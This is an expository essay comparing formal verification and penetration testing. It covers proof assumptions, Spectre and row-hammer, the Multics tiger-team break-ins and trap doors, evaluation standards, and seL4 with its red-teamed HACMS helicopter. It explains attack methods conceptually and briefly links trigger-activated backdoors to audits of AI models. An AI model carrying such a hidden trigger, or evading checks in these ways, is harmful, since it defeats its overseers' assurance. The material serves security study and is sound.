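# Formal verification and penetration testing as assurance against adversaries, and what they imply for AI

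## What a proof shows and what a penetration test shows

Computer security has two main ways of arguing that a system will withstand an intelligent attacker. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program, or a model of one, satisfies a stated specification in every case the specification covers. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, within a set time and scope, to find flaws that an attacker could exploit. Both practices go back to around 1970 and now come up in arguments about AI systems, where people disagree over whether safety requires a guarantee about every possible input or just a good enough search for failures.

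### A proof about one line of code

Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, use this fragment of the programming language C:

`if (i < ARRAY_LEN) { r = a[i]; }`

Here `a` is a list of `ARRAY_LEN` stored values, numbered from 0. A caller supplies a number `i`, and the program copies entry `i` into `r` if `i` is smaller than `ARRAY_LEN`. Without that check, a caller could ask for entry 5,000 of a hundred-entry list and receive whatever is stored at that spot in memory, perhaps part of a password.

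A proof shows that a system meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must do. For this fragment, the specification might be that the program never reads outside the list. Suppose that `i` can be any whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295, the range of an unsigned 32-bit number. A tester could try some of these four billion values, but a proof can cover them all with two cases. If `i` is at least `ARRAY_LEN`, the check fails and the program reads nothing. If `i` is smaller, it lies between 0 and `ARRAY_LEN` − 1, and the list has an entry there. If the programmer had chosen a type that allows negative numbers, the argument would fail, because −1 would pass the check and point to memory just before the list. Whoever was writing the proof would discover the bug when they couldn't show that `i` was at least 0.

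Proofs about real systems are far too long for a human referee to check reliably, so verifiers write them in a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle, HOL4 or Coq that accepts a step only if it follows by the rules of logic. An ambitious goal is to prove functional correctness, which means that the code behaves exactly as its specification says. The specification above is much weaker, since even a program that did nothing would satisfy it.

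All these proofs show that if certain assumptions hold, the property holds for every input in a stated set. This is a worst-case guarantee because it covers every input in the set, not only typical or sampled ones. The proofs assume, for example, that the list really has `ARRAY_LEN` entries, that the compiler translates the line faithfully, and that the processor does what its manual describes. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold, including unproved code, tools and hardware. The verification boundary separates what the proof covers from what people trust without proof.

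Spectre, an attack that became public in January 2018, crosses that boundary in the fragment above. A modern processor predicts the result of a check and starts on the next instruction before the check has finished. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the discarded read may already have altered the cache, a small fast memory that other programs share. One of those programs can time its own memory accesses to work out which part of the cache changed. A route like this, which leaks information outside the intended interface, is called a side channel. Murray and van Oorschot explain that one could model the fragment together with the cache and prove that it touches only the parts of the cache belonging to `i`, `r` and the list. The proof would be sound, but the claim would be false for a real processor because the model leaves out prediction. Adding prediction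 to the model would not settle the matter for good, since another exotic hardware feature may turn out to matter later.

### The fine print

A workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, which Murray and van Oorschot quote, claims that formal methods can prove a system "secure against all possible attacks (up to modeling assumptions)". The qualification in parentheses matters because "secure" might mean that a system withstands the attacks people actually carry out over some period, every possible attack, or every attack open to an adversary with specified powers. Murray and van Oorschot think the report uses the last meaning, but that people outside the field understand it as "every possible attack". In February 2018 they counted over 8,300 web pages on Google that mentioned seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free". The seL4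 project's own FAQ explains why its proofs do not guarantee this.

Row-hammer is another hardware attack, in which repeated access to one row of a memory chip can flip bits in a neighbouring row. In formal models, a memory cell usually changes only when a program writes to it. A row-hammer attack on a verified system therefore shows that the physical machine does not match the model, though the theorem about the model remains true. Whether the two match is an empirical question that further proof cannot settle.

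Murray and van Oorschot sort the assumptions by who controls them. Environmental assumptions concern configuration, and the system's owner can enforce them, for instance by switching off a feature that the proof does not cover. Domain hypotheses concern the world, such as whether memory chips perform to specification, and are outside the owner's control. So are expectations about the attacker, where they see a moral hazard because a verifier can complete a difficult proof by assuming a weaker adversary.

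Finding a proof's assumptions can be hard work. For example, a proof by Khakpour and colleagues about the ARMv7 processor design was meant to establish that ordinary instructions in one process leak nothing to another. The model records what each instruction does to registers, memory and a few other pieces of processor state, but it has no clock, so the theorem holds only for an attacker who cannot measure time. A reader would have to gather this from about 7,000 lines of definitions. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, reported that he needed about a week's work to understand the main seL4 theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

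Herley and van Oorschot wrote in an earlier paper that a formal guarantee "concentrates [remaining] doubt on the assumptions". An auditor of the fragment above no longer has to think about particular values of `i` and can spend all their time on the compiler and the processor. For a large program, this saves a great deal of work. Building a model also reveals flaws, sometimes before any proof is complete. Gavin Lowe used this sort of formal analysis to find and fix a long-standing design flaw in the Needham-Schroeder protocol, a scheme by which two computers establish each other's identity.

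Proofs have drawbacks besides the labour they require. Dowling and Paterson, who analysed the WireGuard protocol for private network connections, added a message so that standard techniques would apply, and proved the altered protocol secure. Outsiders cannot tell from the proof whether the extra message stops a real attack or only makes the proof easier. Murray and van Oorschot borrow the term "dangling proof" for a theorem about a protocol that nobody runs. They also expect a proof to keep some value when one assumption on a long list fails, but they know of no way to measure how much.

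### Attacking the real system

The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes penetration testing as work in which assessors mimic real attacks to find ways round a system's security features. *CHECK penetration testing*, from the UK's NCSC, adds that the testers use "the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". First, the parties fix the rules and management approves the test. In the discovery phase, the testers gather whatever information they can, from open network ports to passwords on discarded paper, and compare it with known vulnerabilities before they attack. If an attack partly succeeds, they often return to discovery with more access. In most tests they also look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single one would. They report their findings throughout the test.

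A red team is a group hired to act as the adversary against a system. Its methods need not be technical. According to NIST, penetration testers may steal equipment or call the help desk posing as a user. Fuzzing is an automated method that runs a program on a very large number of generated inputs to find crashes or wrong results, usually with a tool that detects memory errors.

A successful break-in establishes that the system has a flaw. This result doesn't depend on the accuracy of a model, because the tester attacked the real system, with its actual compiler, processor and staff. The great strength of penetration testing is that a tester can cross the verification boundary without knowing it is there. A failed attempt shows only that a particular team, with the time and access it had, found nothing. Murray and van Oorschot point out that a clean fuzzing run gives assurance only if the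 program in use never reaches a state that it did not reach under test. They think the chance of that is vanishingly small for any non-trivial program, though they admit to relying on intuition.

### Why an adversary differs from chance

If none of *n* independent tests fails, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explains this "rule of three" to surgeons and credits it to the statistician James Hanley. If each test fails with probability *p*, all *n* tests pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest *p* compatible with the clean record at the 95% level. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

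Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The absence of such cases was compatible with a true rate as high as 4 in 1,000 operations in one series and 120 in 1,000 in another.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and come from the same source as the cases being predicted. This is reasonable enough for surgeons, since next year's patients will resemble last year's, but it fails for attackers.

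Suppose the programmer of the earlier fragment wants to copy four entries, starting from entry `i`, and writes the check as `i + 4 <= ARRAY_LEN`. 32-bit arithmetic wraps round to 0 after 4,294,967,295, so for the four largest values of `i` the sum is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The check passes, and the program reads outside the list. Roughly one input in a billion fails (four in 4.3 billion), so a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of hitting one. In the other 99.9% of cases, the tester finds no failures and correctly reports a failure rate below three in a million, and the program is very reliable for users whose inputs arrive at random.

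An attacker who reads the line and knows that sums wrap will type 4,294,967,295 at the first attempt. The failure rate depends on how the inputs arise, and the attacker chooses them. (A proof would catch this bug if the arithmetic in the model wrapped as the machine's does. In a model with ordinary unlimited whole numbers the proof would go through and the bug would stay.)

Penetration testers work in the same way as this attacker. Matt Bishop (2026) describes their "flaw hypothesis methodology" in *Lecture 23* of a security course at the University of California, Davis. Testers learn everything they can about the system and its operating procedures, look for inconsistencies in its interfaces, and compare it with other systems whose flaws they know. They then form a hypothesis about where a flaw lies. Reading the code may be enough to confirm it, without a live experiment. Next, they ask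 whether other parts of the system share the weakness. None of this is sampling, so the rule of three does not apply. The difference is clearest with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. A record of repelling attackers who had not studied the defence is poor evidence about attackers who have.

### Paddy and Brian

Even if both sides search blindly, the attacker keeps an advantage. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson illustrated this with a small model in his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants a list of informers from the British Army's computer. Brian must stop him. The computer runs a large product such as Windows 2000, assumed to have 1,000,000 bugs, each of which takes an average of 1,000,000,000 hours of testing to appear. Testing therefore reveals about one bug every 1,000 hours.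 Paddy can test for 1,000 hours a year, so he finds one bug a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and friends in allied governments, which give him 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

To stop Paddy, Brian must find the same bug. Anderson writes that after a year Brian has found 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. But at one bug per 1,000 hours, the paper's ten million hours of testing yield only 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total, so Brian's chance is 1%. The printed results would need 100 million hours, so a zero has probably been dropped. The paper also says that Brian will have found the bug after ten years, which is too strong either way. Because a random search finds some bugs repeatedly and misses others, his chance by then is about 10% with the printed hours and about 63% with ten times as many.

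The conclusion survives the slip, since the corrected figures leave the defender worse off. After ten years Paddy has found about ten bugs, and even with the larger budget, the chance that Brian has found all ten is around 1%. Brian would need three billion hours of testing to be 95% sure of having found one particular bug, which would take 300 years at the printed rate.

The model is open to dispute because it depends on every bug being equally hard to find and on different testers finding different bugs. Real attackers and defenders often reason from the same knowledge of past flaws, so they may well look in the same places, and their findings may overlap by more than 1%. How much more would have to be measured, and cheap search by AI systems changes how many hours each side can spend looking.

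Anderson considers three ways out of this problem. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy then needs a hundred volunteers, or a grey market in which to trade what he knows, but he still spends far less than Brian. Second, one repair may remove many bugs. If half the critical ones are stack overflows, a common kind of memory error, a new compiler might eliminate them all. Third, designers can make the security-critical part, called the trusted computing base, so small that defenders can find every bug in it. Proof is most useful when this part is small, because it rules out a stated class of bug there for every input, so Brian no longer has to find those bugs before Paddy does. Anderson doubted that the big software vendors would ship such a small trusted computing base any time soon, because it would make applications harder to write and put off the developers on whom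 a platform depends. Engineers had understood the idea of a small trusted base "in an empirical way" by the early 1970s.

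## The Multics break-ins and the evaluation rules that followed

The US Air Force needed a small trusted base because it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It didn't trust its machines to stop users from reading data above their clearance, so it bought separate computers for separate levels of secrecy or cleared every user to the highest level. Guards and locked rooms could keep strangers out, but they couldn't stop an enemy agent who had a legitimate account and could write programs.

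### Tiger teams and the reference monitor

The Air Force tested existing computers against such a user by sending in "tiger teams", the red teams of the day, who logged in with limited access and tried to reach files they had no right to see. Roger Schell, an officer who took part, describes several of these exercises in *Computer Security* (1979). On an IBM 370 that held procurement secrets, the team asked for the password file by name and the machine printed it. The Pentagon's GCOS system left part of its password list in memory, where a user could print it without leaving a trace. An intelligence organisation then worked hard to fix GCOS, but the team easily got round the fixes. In every exercise Schell joined, the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days.

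A panel advising the Air Force nevertheless thought little of tiger teams. Its report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), was written by the consultant James P. Anderson, not the Ross Anderson of the Paddy and Brian model. No tiger team was known to have failed to break in. But the results depended heavily on who was on the team, and if a team did fail, the panel wrote, the security of the system would be unknown.

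The panel proposed building systems around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device. It called the software part of this mechanism the security kernel. The reference monitor had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyze completely. GCOS, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was far too big for such an analysis. Certification would require a proof that the model of the system was secure and a demonstration that the system as built matched the model. The panel hoped that shared machines would cut the cost of classified computing by 20 to 40 percent.

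### Breaking into Multics

The most promising starting point was Multics, a multi-user system from MIT that Honeywell sold. Its designers had made security a goal from the beginning. Honeywell at first turned down an Air Force proposal to improve it, saying it was secure enough, so the Air Force set out to collect evidence. Paul Karger and Schell published the results in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974) and reprinted them with commentary in *Thirty Years Later* (2002).

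Both men had worked on Multics at MIT but had left months before the evaluation came up. They attacked machines at MIT and at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix, where the Air Force bought computer time like any other customer. They had no privileged accounts on these machines, but any user at MIT could read the source code. The two men also had a duplicate Multics at an Air Force laboratory, where they debugged each attack before trying it at MIT. The work took less than half of one person's time, and they aimed to find only one flaw in each of three areas: the hardware, the software and the operating procedures.

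Multics divided memory into segments, and the processor was supposed to check every reference to a segment against the user's permissions. Karger and Schell wrote a program to look for random faults in this hardware. It ran a test once a minute, such as an attempt to write without permission. The program ran for 1,100 hours over a year, and no component failed. While experimenting with it, they found a sequence of instructions that skipped the check. An "execute" instruction in one segment ran an instruction in a second, which followed a pointer to a third, and the processor ignored the permissions on the third. Honeywell indicated informally that its engineers had introduced the error in a modification at MIT and had then made the same change everywhere else.

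The software flaws came from shortcuts. Multics ran programs in concentric "rings", with the most trusted code in ring 0. When a user's program called ring 0 to store something at an address, a routine first checked that the user could write there. Karger and Schell supplied a pointer that changed each time the machine followed it, so the routine checked a permitted address and ring 0 then wrote to a forbidden one. Another flaw arose when the designers moved a privileged module out of ring 0 to make it faster, although it relied on a register that any user could set. They had also unlocked a second register for the convenience of language designers, without finishing the search for code that relied on the lock. Karger and Schell correctly guessed that the search had missed some.

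These flaws let the attackers get around the procedural controls by impersonating any user, including the security officer, and resetting the dates that library staff checked for signs of tampering. Tom Van Vleck, who wrote the password code, recalls in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security* that the team handed him his own password on a slip of paper. His code stored each password as its square with some bits removed, and the team needed only a few hundred guesses to reverse that.

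Karger and Schell reported that the break-ins took a total of 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time, not counting the hardware-testing program or the work on the password cipher. They identified two of the software flaws in half an hour each. They still rated Multics well above its competitors and thought it could serve users who all held at least a Secret clearance.

Honeywell's next machine, the 6180, enforced the rings in hardware, which removed the flaws the testers had reported. The testers then found and exploited a new one in under five hours. Honeywell had introduced it during the conversion by merging tables that the old machine kept apart, which gave users a second route to a highly privileged set of routines. In September 1973 the testers used the flaw to put an unauthorised message on the operator's console in Phoenix, and Honeywell did not identify the cause until March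 1974. MIT's engineers knew of other holes, and Jerome Saltzer's February 1974 memo, *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*, enclosed an updated list of those they had verified but not yet fixed.

### Two planted backdoors

Karger and Schell also planted a backdoor (they called it a trap door), a hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger. They changed the compiled code of a ring 0 routine in MIT's library so that a caller who supplied a particular 72-bit key could read or write any word in ring 0. A tester trying a million keys a second would need about 150 million years to try all of the roughly 4.7 × 10²¹ possibilities. Reading the source code wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, because they had altered only the compiled copy. They briefed Honeywell in the spring of 1973, and Honeywell recompiled the routine before the backdoor could spread to other sites.

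Honeywell shipped 6180 software containing a backdoor to customers, and Karger and Schell confirmed that the backdoor had reached the Pentagon. It was harmless as installed, but changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. Their 1974 report hinted at the backdoor, but nobody found it until about a year later, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

Accounts of the backdoor conflict. Schell wrote in 1979 that the manufacturer could not find it even when told how it worked, and that the same password-protected backdoor went out to every site. He seems to have conflated two backdoors. Van Vleck says that nobody ever discovered a backdoor in a 6180. The 2002 paper is the most credible account because it names the routine and the customer and comes from the people who planted the backdoor.

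The 1974 report also described a doctored compiler, which nobody had yet built, that could insert backdoors into the programs it compiled, including later versions of itself. Recompiling everything from clean source code would not remove them. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, later built such a compiler and described it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. Auditors of AI models now search for planted flaws that are likewise invisible until someone supplies the trigger.

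### Penetrate and patch

After a break-in, the manufacturer would repair the holes and the testers would try again. Schell thought the Air Force was lucky that its computers were so bad, because the greater danger would come when the testers finally failed and people began to treat "no tiger team got in" as an argument for security.

He gave several reasons for distrusting this cycle of "penetrate and patch". New teams found holes after earlier teams had found all they could, and a real attacker would bring new people. Repairs were as error-prone as the original work, as the 6180 had shown. Junior staff could break in, so the skill was not rare. An attacker could also rehearse on another copy of the machine. Tiger teams mostly looked for accidental flaws, while a serious enemy would plant a flaw designed to escape detection.

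Most of this evidence concerns weak systems, and it doesn't show that patching would fail on a much better one. The argument about planted flaws is stronger because it applies however good the original system is. Schell's alternative was a kernel of perhaps ten to twenty small routines, built to a mathematical model, with a proof that no program outside the kernel could access forbidden information. The evaluator would then only have to check that the kernel followed the model. He called such a design "penetration-proof". But by his own account, Multics had the best security design of any system his teams met, and they got in through flaws in its implementation, which a proof about the design alone would not have fixed.

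The Air Force stopped the work in August 1976. Schell estimated that it had cost $8 million and that another $10 million would have produced a full prototype. He considered the basic technology "well in hand". Schroeder, Clark and Saltzer, who had tried to rebuild Multics in this way, were more cautious. They concluded in *The Multics Kernel Design Project* that verifiable kernels "may someday be feasible".

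Other people tried to make penetration testing more systematic instead. The flaw hypothesis method, which Bishop's lecture describes, grew out of tests that the contractor System Development Corporation ran on its clients' computers. Testers list the flaws they suspect. They rank them by how likely each is, how easy it would be to exploit and how much control it would give, according to the glossary entry *flaw hypothesis methodology* from ATIS, a US telecommunications standards body. According to course slides from UC Davis' *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025), the value of a study lies in its documentation and conclusions, such as whether a kind of flaw is endemic, rather than in whether the testers got in.

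This partly answers the panel's complaint about tiger teams, because a written list lets outsiders see what the testers considered and what they left out. Karger and Schell had worked in much the same way, as their guess about the unlocked register shows.

### The Orange Book and the Common Criteria

The US Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria of 1985, known as the Orange Book, called for both formal verification and penetration testing. Its product classes rose from D through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. The criteria required security testing from C1 upwards, according to *A Guide to Understanding Security Testing and Test Documentation for Trusted Systems*, from the US National Computer Security Center. They required penetration testing from B2 upwards, as Weissman explains in *Security Penetration Testing Guideline*, which recommends the flaw hypothesis method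 as the best available. Multics reached B2 in 1985, with improvements that the break-ins had prompted.

Class A1 required much the same features as B3, plus proof about the design. The developer had to write a formal model of the security policy and a formal top-level specification of the trusted computing base, then show that the two agreed, using formal techniques where available. An informal demonstration that the code matched the specification was enough. Formal verification therefore stopped at the design, and testers could use the mapping between the design and the code to decide where to attack. A1 developers also had to build new versions from source with a strictly controlled compiler, a rule that Karger and Schell trace to their warning about doctored compilers.

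Only a handful of products reached A1, among them Honeywell's SCOMP and a kernel called GEMSOS. Digital Equipment Corporation built a kernel for its VAX computers to the A1 requirements, but cancelled it in 1990 before it went on sale. Vendors said customers would not pay for high assurance, while customers said nobody had offered it in a mainstream product. Evaluation was also slow, and changing a product could mean repeating much of it. Schell claimed in 2013 that the techniques of the 1980s had produced "bug-free software". Cryptosmith's *The "Bug-Free Software" fallacy* (2013) replied that the software was merely "too hard to patch" and that its owners protected it with physical security and procedures.

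By 2002 Karger and Schell thought that security had worsened. They saw few if any fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability, but most products lacked protections that Multics had offered in the early 1970s. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of the space set aside for it, were now among the most common ways to break in. Multics had suffered almost none, partly because its programming language, PL/I, required a maximum length for every string and partly because its hardware prevented data from being executed as instructions. Systems had also grown. A security add-on for Linux, with its sample policy, took up nearly three times as much space as the whole Multics ring 0 supervisor of 1973. Karger and Schell called authorised hacking "utterly useless" for finding malicious code that stays inactive until it receives a secret key, though they accepted that it finds other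 flaws.

The Common Criteria, an international standard, replaced the Orange Book around the turn of the century. The highest of its seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL7, requires a formal model of the security policy and formal descriptions of the product's interfaces and high-level design. Evaluators must also analyze the product for vulnerabilities themselves and run penetration tests, assuming a highly capable attacker. They examine the source code and the developer's account of how it corresponds to the design, but EAL7 doesn't require a machine-checked proof that the code is correct. The seL4 project later produced such a proof for its kernel. The few products certified at EAL7 tend to be small and simple, such as data diodes, which let information through in only one direction.

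The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria keeps the seven levels, but the rules on using them give little reason to seek the highest. Under a 2014 agreement, member countries generally recognise each other's certificates only up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 where they have agreed common requirements for a type of product. The US scheme evaluates products against standard requirements of this sort and no longer offers a range of levels. The European Union's scheme, which has applied since February 2025, bases its "substantial" and "high" grades on the depth of the vulnerability analysis. Most official certification therefore relies on examination and testing, and only rarely includes formal proof.

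### Two objections to program proof

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the idea of proving programs correct in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, which exposes mistakes. Proofs about programs, they said, are too long and dull to go through this process. They imagined a programmer whose computer returns thousands of lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED", and saw little reason for him to feel reassured.

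Modern proof assistants solve most of this problem. The checker, which accepts or rejects each step of a proof, can be quite small, and many people use the same one for unrelated work, so it gets more scrutiny than any single program proof would. But someone must still read the specification, and De Millo and his colleagues had warned that the specifications of real systems fill volumes.

James Fetzer, a philosopher, made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that one can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, so only observation can support the claim that a particular machine carries out the algorithm. Row-hammer attacks exploit this gap between model and machine, and a better proof checker cannot close it. Several verification researchers replied angrily that Fetzer had misrepresented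 their claims, and the careful ones had always stated their assumptions. But the Multics processor shows that his point matters in practice, since a proof based on the hardware manual would have missed the permission check that Honeywell's engineers had broken.

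## The seL4 microkernel and the red-teamed aircraft built on it

In 2009 an Australian team finished the sort of proof that Schell had wanted, and extended it from the design to the C code. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the team's small operating-system kernel and the machine-checked proof of its functional correctness. As far as the team knew, nobody had proved this before for a complete, general-purpose kernel. DARPA, the US military's research agency, later put seL4 into a quadcopter and a full-sized helicopter under a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), and hired professional attackers to try to break into both.

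### What a microkernel does

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a flaw in it can defeat every protection in the software that runs on it. Most kernels contain device drivers, file systems and network software. A microkernel runs these as ordinary programs and keeps only the code that needs unrestricted access. seL4 is a microkernel that gives each program its own region of memory, divides processor time among programs, passes messages between them and checks permissions. A program can use a page of memory or a channel to another program only if it holds a capability for it, which is a token that the kernel stores and programs cannot forge.

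An attacker who exploits a buffer overflow to take over a sound card driver can stop the sound, but cannot access other programs unless the driver holds capabilities for them. The kernel that enforces this restriction has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, which is small enough to analyze completely, as the 1972 panel required of a reference monitor.

### Three descriptions of one kernel

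The team described the kernel's behaviour at three levels of detail. The abstract specification, about 4,900 lines in the language of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, states what each request to the kernel does. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is the program that runs. For example, in the abstract specification, the scheduler, which picks the next thread to run, may pick any ready thread or an idle thread. In the executable specification, it searches a set of queues from the highest priority down. The C code does the same search with pointers and arrays.

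Refinement connects these levels. A concrete system refines an abstract one if the abstract system allows everything the concrete one can do. To prove this, the team defined a relation *R* between abstract and concrete states. They showed that whenever an abstract state *σ* is related to a concrete state *s*, and the concrete system can step from *s* to *s′*, the abstract system can step from *σ* to some *σ′* related to *s′*. So if the two systems start in related states, the abstract system can match every step of any concrete run. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, so the C code refines the abstract specification too.

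The proof rules out buffer overflows. If the kernel copied a message into a space of 100 words without checking the message's length, a message of 101 words would overwrite whatever came next in memory, perhaps a program's capabilities. Sending a message doesn't alter capabilities in this way in the abstract specification, so no abstract step would match what the C code had done, and the proof would fail. The verifiers would probably notice the bug sooner, because they also have to show that every pointer the C code follows leads to an object of the right type.

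The model lets user programs do anything to the memory they can reach and make any request of the kernel, so the theorem covers hostile programs too. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* lists other errors that functional correctness rules out in the verified versions of the kernel, including null pointers, memory leaks and arithmetic overflow.

The security of the specification had to be proved separately. Later proofs established that it enforces integrity, meaning that no program changes data without authorisation, and confidentiality, meaning that no program learns another's data without authorisation. Integrity carries over from the specification to the code by refinement, but confidentiality does not always do so. The specification lets the scheduler pick any ready thread, so a C scheduler that ran thread A whenever a secret bit was 1, and thread B whenever it was 0, would refine the specification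 and still reveal the secret. According to the seL4 project, the confidentiality theorem therefore applies between separate security domains, which a dedicated scheduler runs in turn, but not between arbitrary threads. Both security theorems also assume that whoever sets up the system hands out the right capabilities. For some versions of seL4, the project has verified a tool that does this when the machine starts.

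On some processors, a further proof shows that the binary machine code correctly implements the C code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. If a doctored compiler inserted a backdoor into the kernel, the proof would fail unless the compiler had also corrupted the checking tools.

### Effort and defects

Klein and colleagues report that designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and the proof took about 20. Nine of the 20 went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. The proof ran to 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that it had grown to about 480,000 lines by the time the team had added more properties.

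The 2009 team thought it could verify another kernel of this kind in six person-years. For comparison, it quoted a rule of thumb that certification at the Common Criteria's second-highest level costs $10,000 per line of code. At that rate, certifying seL4 would cost $87 million and would not include a proof about the code. An attempt to verify a kernel at the University of California, Los Angeles, in the 1970s had finished 90% of its specification and 20% of its proofs in five person-years, and the simplifications needed for the proof made the kernel about ten times slower. seL4 performs about as well as comparable unverified kernels.

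Student projects and work on an Intel version had revealed 16 defects in the C code before the team began to verify it in earnest. Verification found another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or code that somebody had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. For example, the interrupt controller returned 255 to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but one piece of code checked for zero. The team had found deeper mistakes, such as missing checks on user input, while proving earlier that the two specifications agreed. That stage led to some 500 changes, about half of them because of bugs.

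Ordinary use of the kernel had revealed 16 of the 160 known defects and missed the other 144 (90%), even though most of those were simple. These figures don't compare proof with penetration testing, because the people who found the 16 weren't attacking the kernel.

Changing a verified kernel can require a lot of new proof work. The team took a day to write a new request that bundled several existing ones, and less than a week to adjust the proof. Another change, which altered how programs reply to messages, affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke facts that proofs about other parts of the kernel relied on. The amount of work involved helps explain why the proofs cover only some versions of seL4. The project has proofs for Arm, RISC-V and Intel processors, but not every property is proved on every platform. The version that runs on several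 processor cores at once and the version that uses VT-x, Intel's hardware support for virtual machines, are unverified, although they share much of their source code with the verified versions.

### What remains on trust

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what lies beyond the verification boundary. The first item is assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm, which mostly handles entry to and exit from the kernel. If this code failed to restore a register when switching programs, one program could receive another's data, and the theorem would not exclude it. The theorem also starts from a kernel that is already running correctly, so it leaves out about 1,200 lines of boot code. The team had proved an earlier version of that code correct, but only down to a detailed design.

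The proof also assumes that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts. Row-hammer attacks break this assumption. The model leaves out the caches, including the one that stores recent translations from a program's addresses to physical ones. If the kernel took a page of memory away from a program but failed to clear the old translation, the program might keep using the page. The proof assumes that the assembly routines for clearing caches work, so the developers test them heavily.

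A subtler gap arises because the kernel accesses memory through translation tables that it also edits. The team worked out the conditions under which this is harmless and proved that the kernel meets them. Isabelle did not check that the list of conditions was complete, and the project tells readers "you have to trust us" on this point.

Some devices, such as network cards, can read and write memory without going through the processor, so they bypass the kernel's checks. The proof assumes that a system has no such devices or that they do not misbehave. A malicious driver could instruct a network card to overwrite the kernel, so the project warns that drivers for these devices need verifying too. Many machines have a unit that confines each device to certain areas of memory, but then the kernel must also control that unit correctly.

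The last item applies only to confidentiality. The proof assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can pass, but the seL4 project says the model omits some.

### Timing channels and Spectre

Suppose two programs take turns on one processor. One encrypts messages with a secret key, and an attacker controls the other. The attacker fills the cache with their own data. When the encryption program runs, it looks up table entries that depend on the key. Loading them pushes some of the attacker's data out of the cache. The attacker then reads all their data again and times each read. The slow reads show which parts of the cache the encryption program used, and therefore something about the key.

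Every memory access in this attack was authorised, and the kernel followed its specification throughout. The attack does not disprove the confidentiality theorem, because the theorem's model has no cache or clock. The proof covers the kernel's storage channels, where one program could leave data for another to read, but not timing channels.

A careful programmer can write encryption code whose memory accesses do not depend on the key. Spectre weakens that defence because instructions a processor runs after a wrong guess can still access the cache in a way that depends on a secret, even if the source code looks safe.

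Timing leaks don't invalidate the proofs of functional correctness and integrity, since neither theorem covers what a program can infer from timing. But a drone that leaks a key may soon be under an attacker's control, because whoever holds the key can send commands that the drone accepts as genuine.

The seL4 developers' reply is "time protection", the idea that the kernel should isolate programs in time as it already does in memory. The kernel gives each security domain a separate part of any cache it can divide. Whenever it switches domains, it clears whatever it cannot divide, such as the record the processor uses to make its guesses. It also makes every switch take the same length of time, because the clearing time could otherwise reveal how much there was to clear. A proof of time protection would have to show that nothing one domain did could affect the timing that the next one observes,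 but it would not have to predict how long any instruction takes. Time protection depends on processors that let the kernel clear all the relevant state, and many do not. Members of the group have worked on proofs of time protection for abstract models, but the seL4 project still lists timing channels as outside its confidentiality theorem.

### Flaws reported since the proof

The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code. People have found defects in unverified versions, including the multicore and VT-x ones. In the verified versions, they have found small defects in every area the proof doesn't cover, from the boot code to the assumptions about hardware and compilers.

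This is good evidence that the proof holds, but the developers keep the tally themselves, and it counts only departures from the specification. If the specification allowed something harmful, the code could do it and the tally would stay at zero. The developers test verified code partly to find out whether the specification describes what they meant.

### The red team and the quadcopter

In HACMS, which ran from 2012 to 2017, a group led by the avionics company Rockwell Collins rebuilt the software of a commercial quadcopter and then of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The attackers had complete knowledge of each design, including the source code, but no physical access, and attacks on the hardware were out of scope. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues explain in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that they also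 did not guarantee that commands would get through if someone jammed or flooded the radio link, since nobody can stop an attacker from transmitting.

The red team first spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. They compromised the Little Bird helicopter within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory errors in third-party components. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers had been confident the helicopter was immune, but the red team then reached its flight-control computer.

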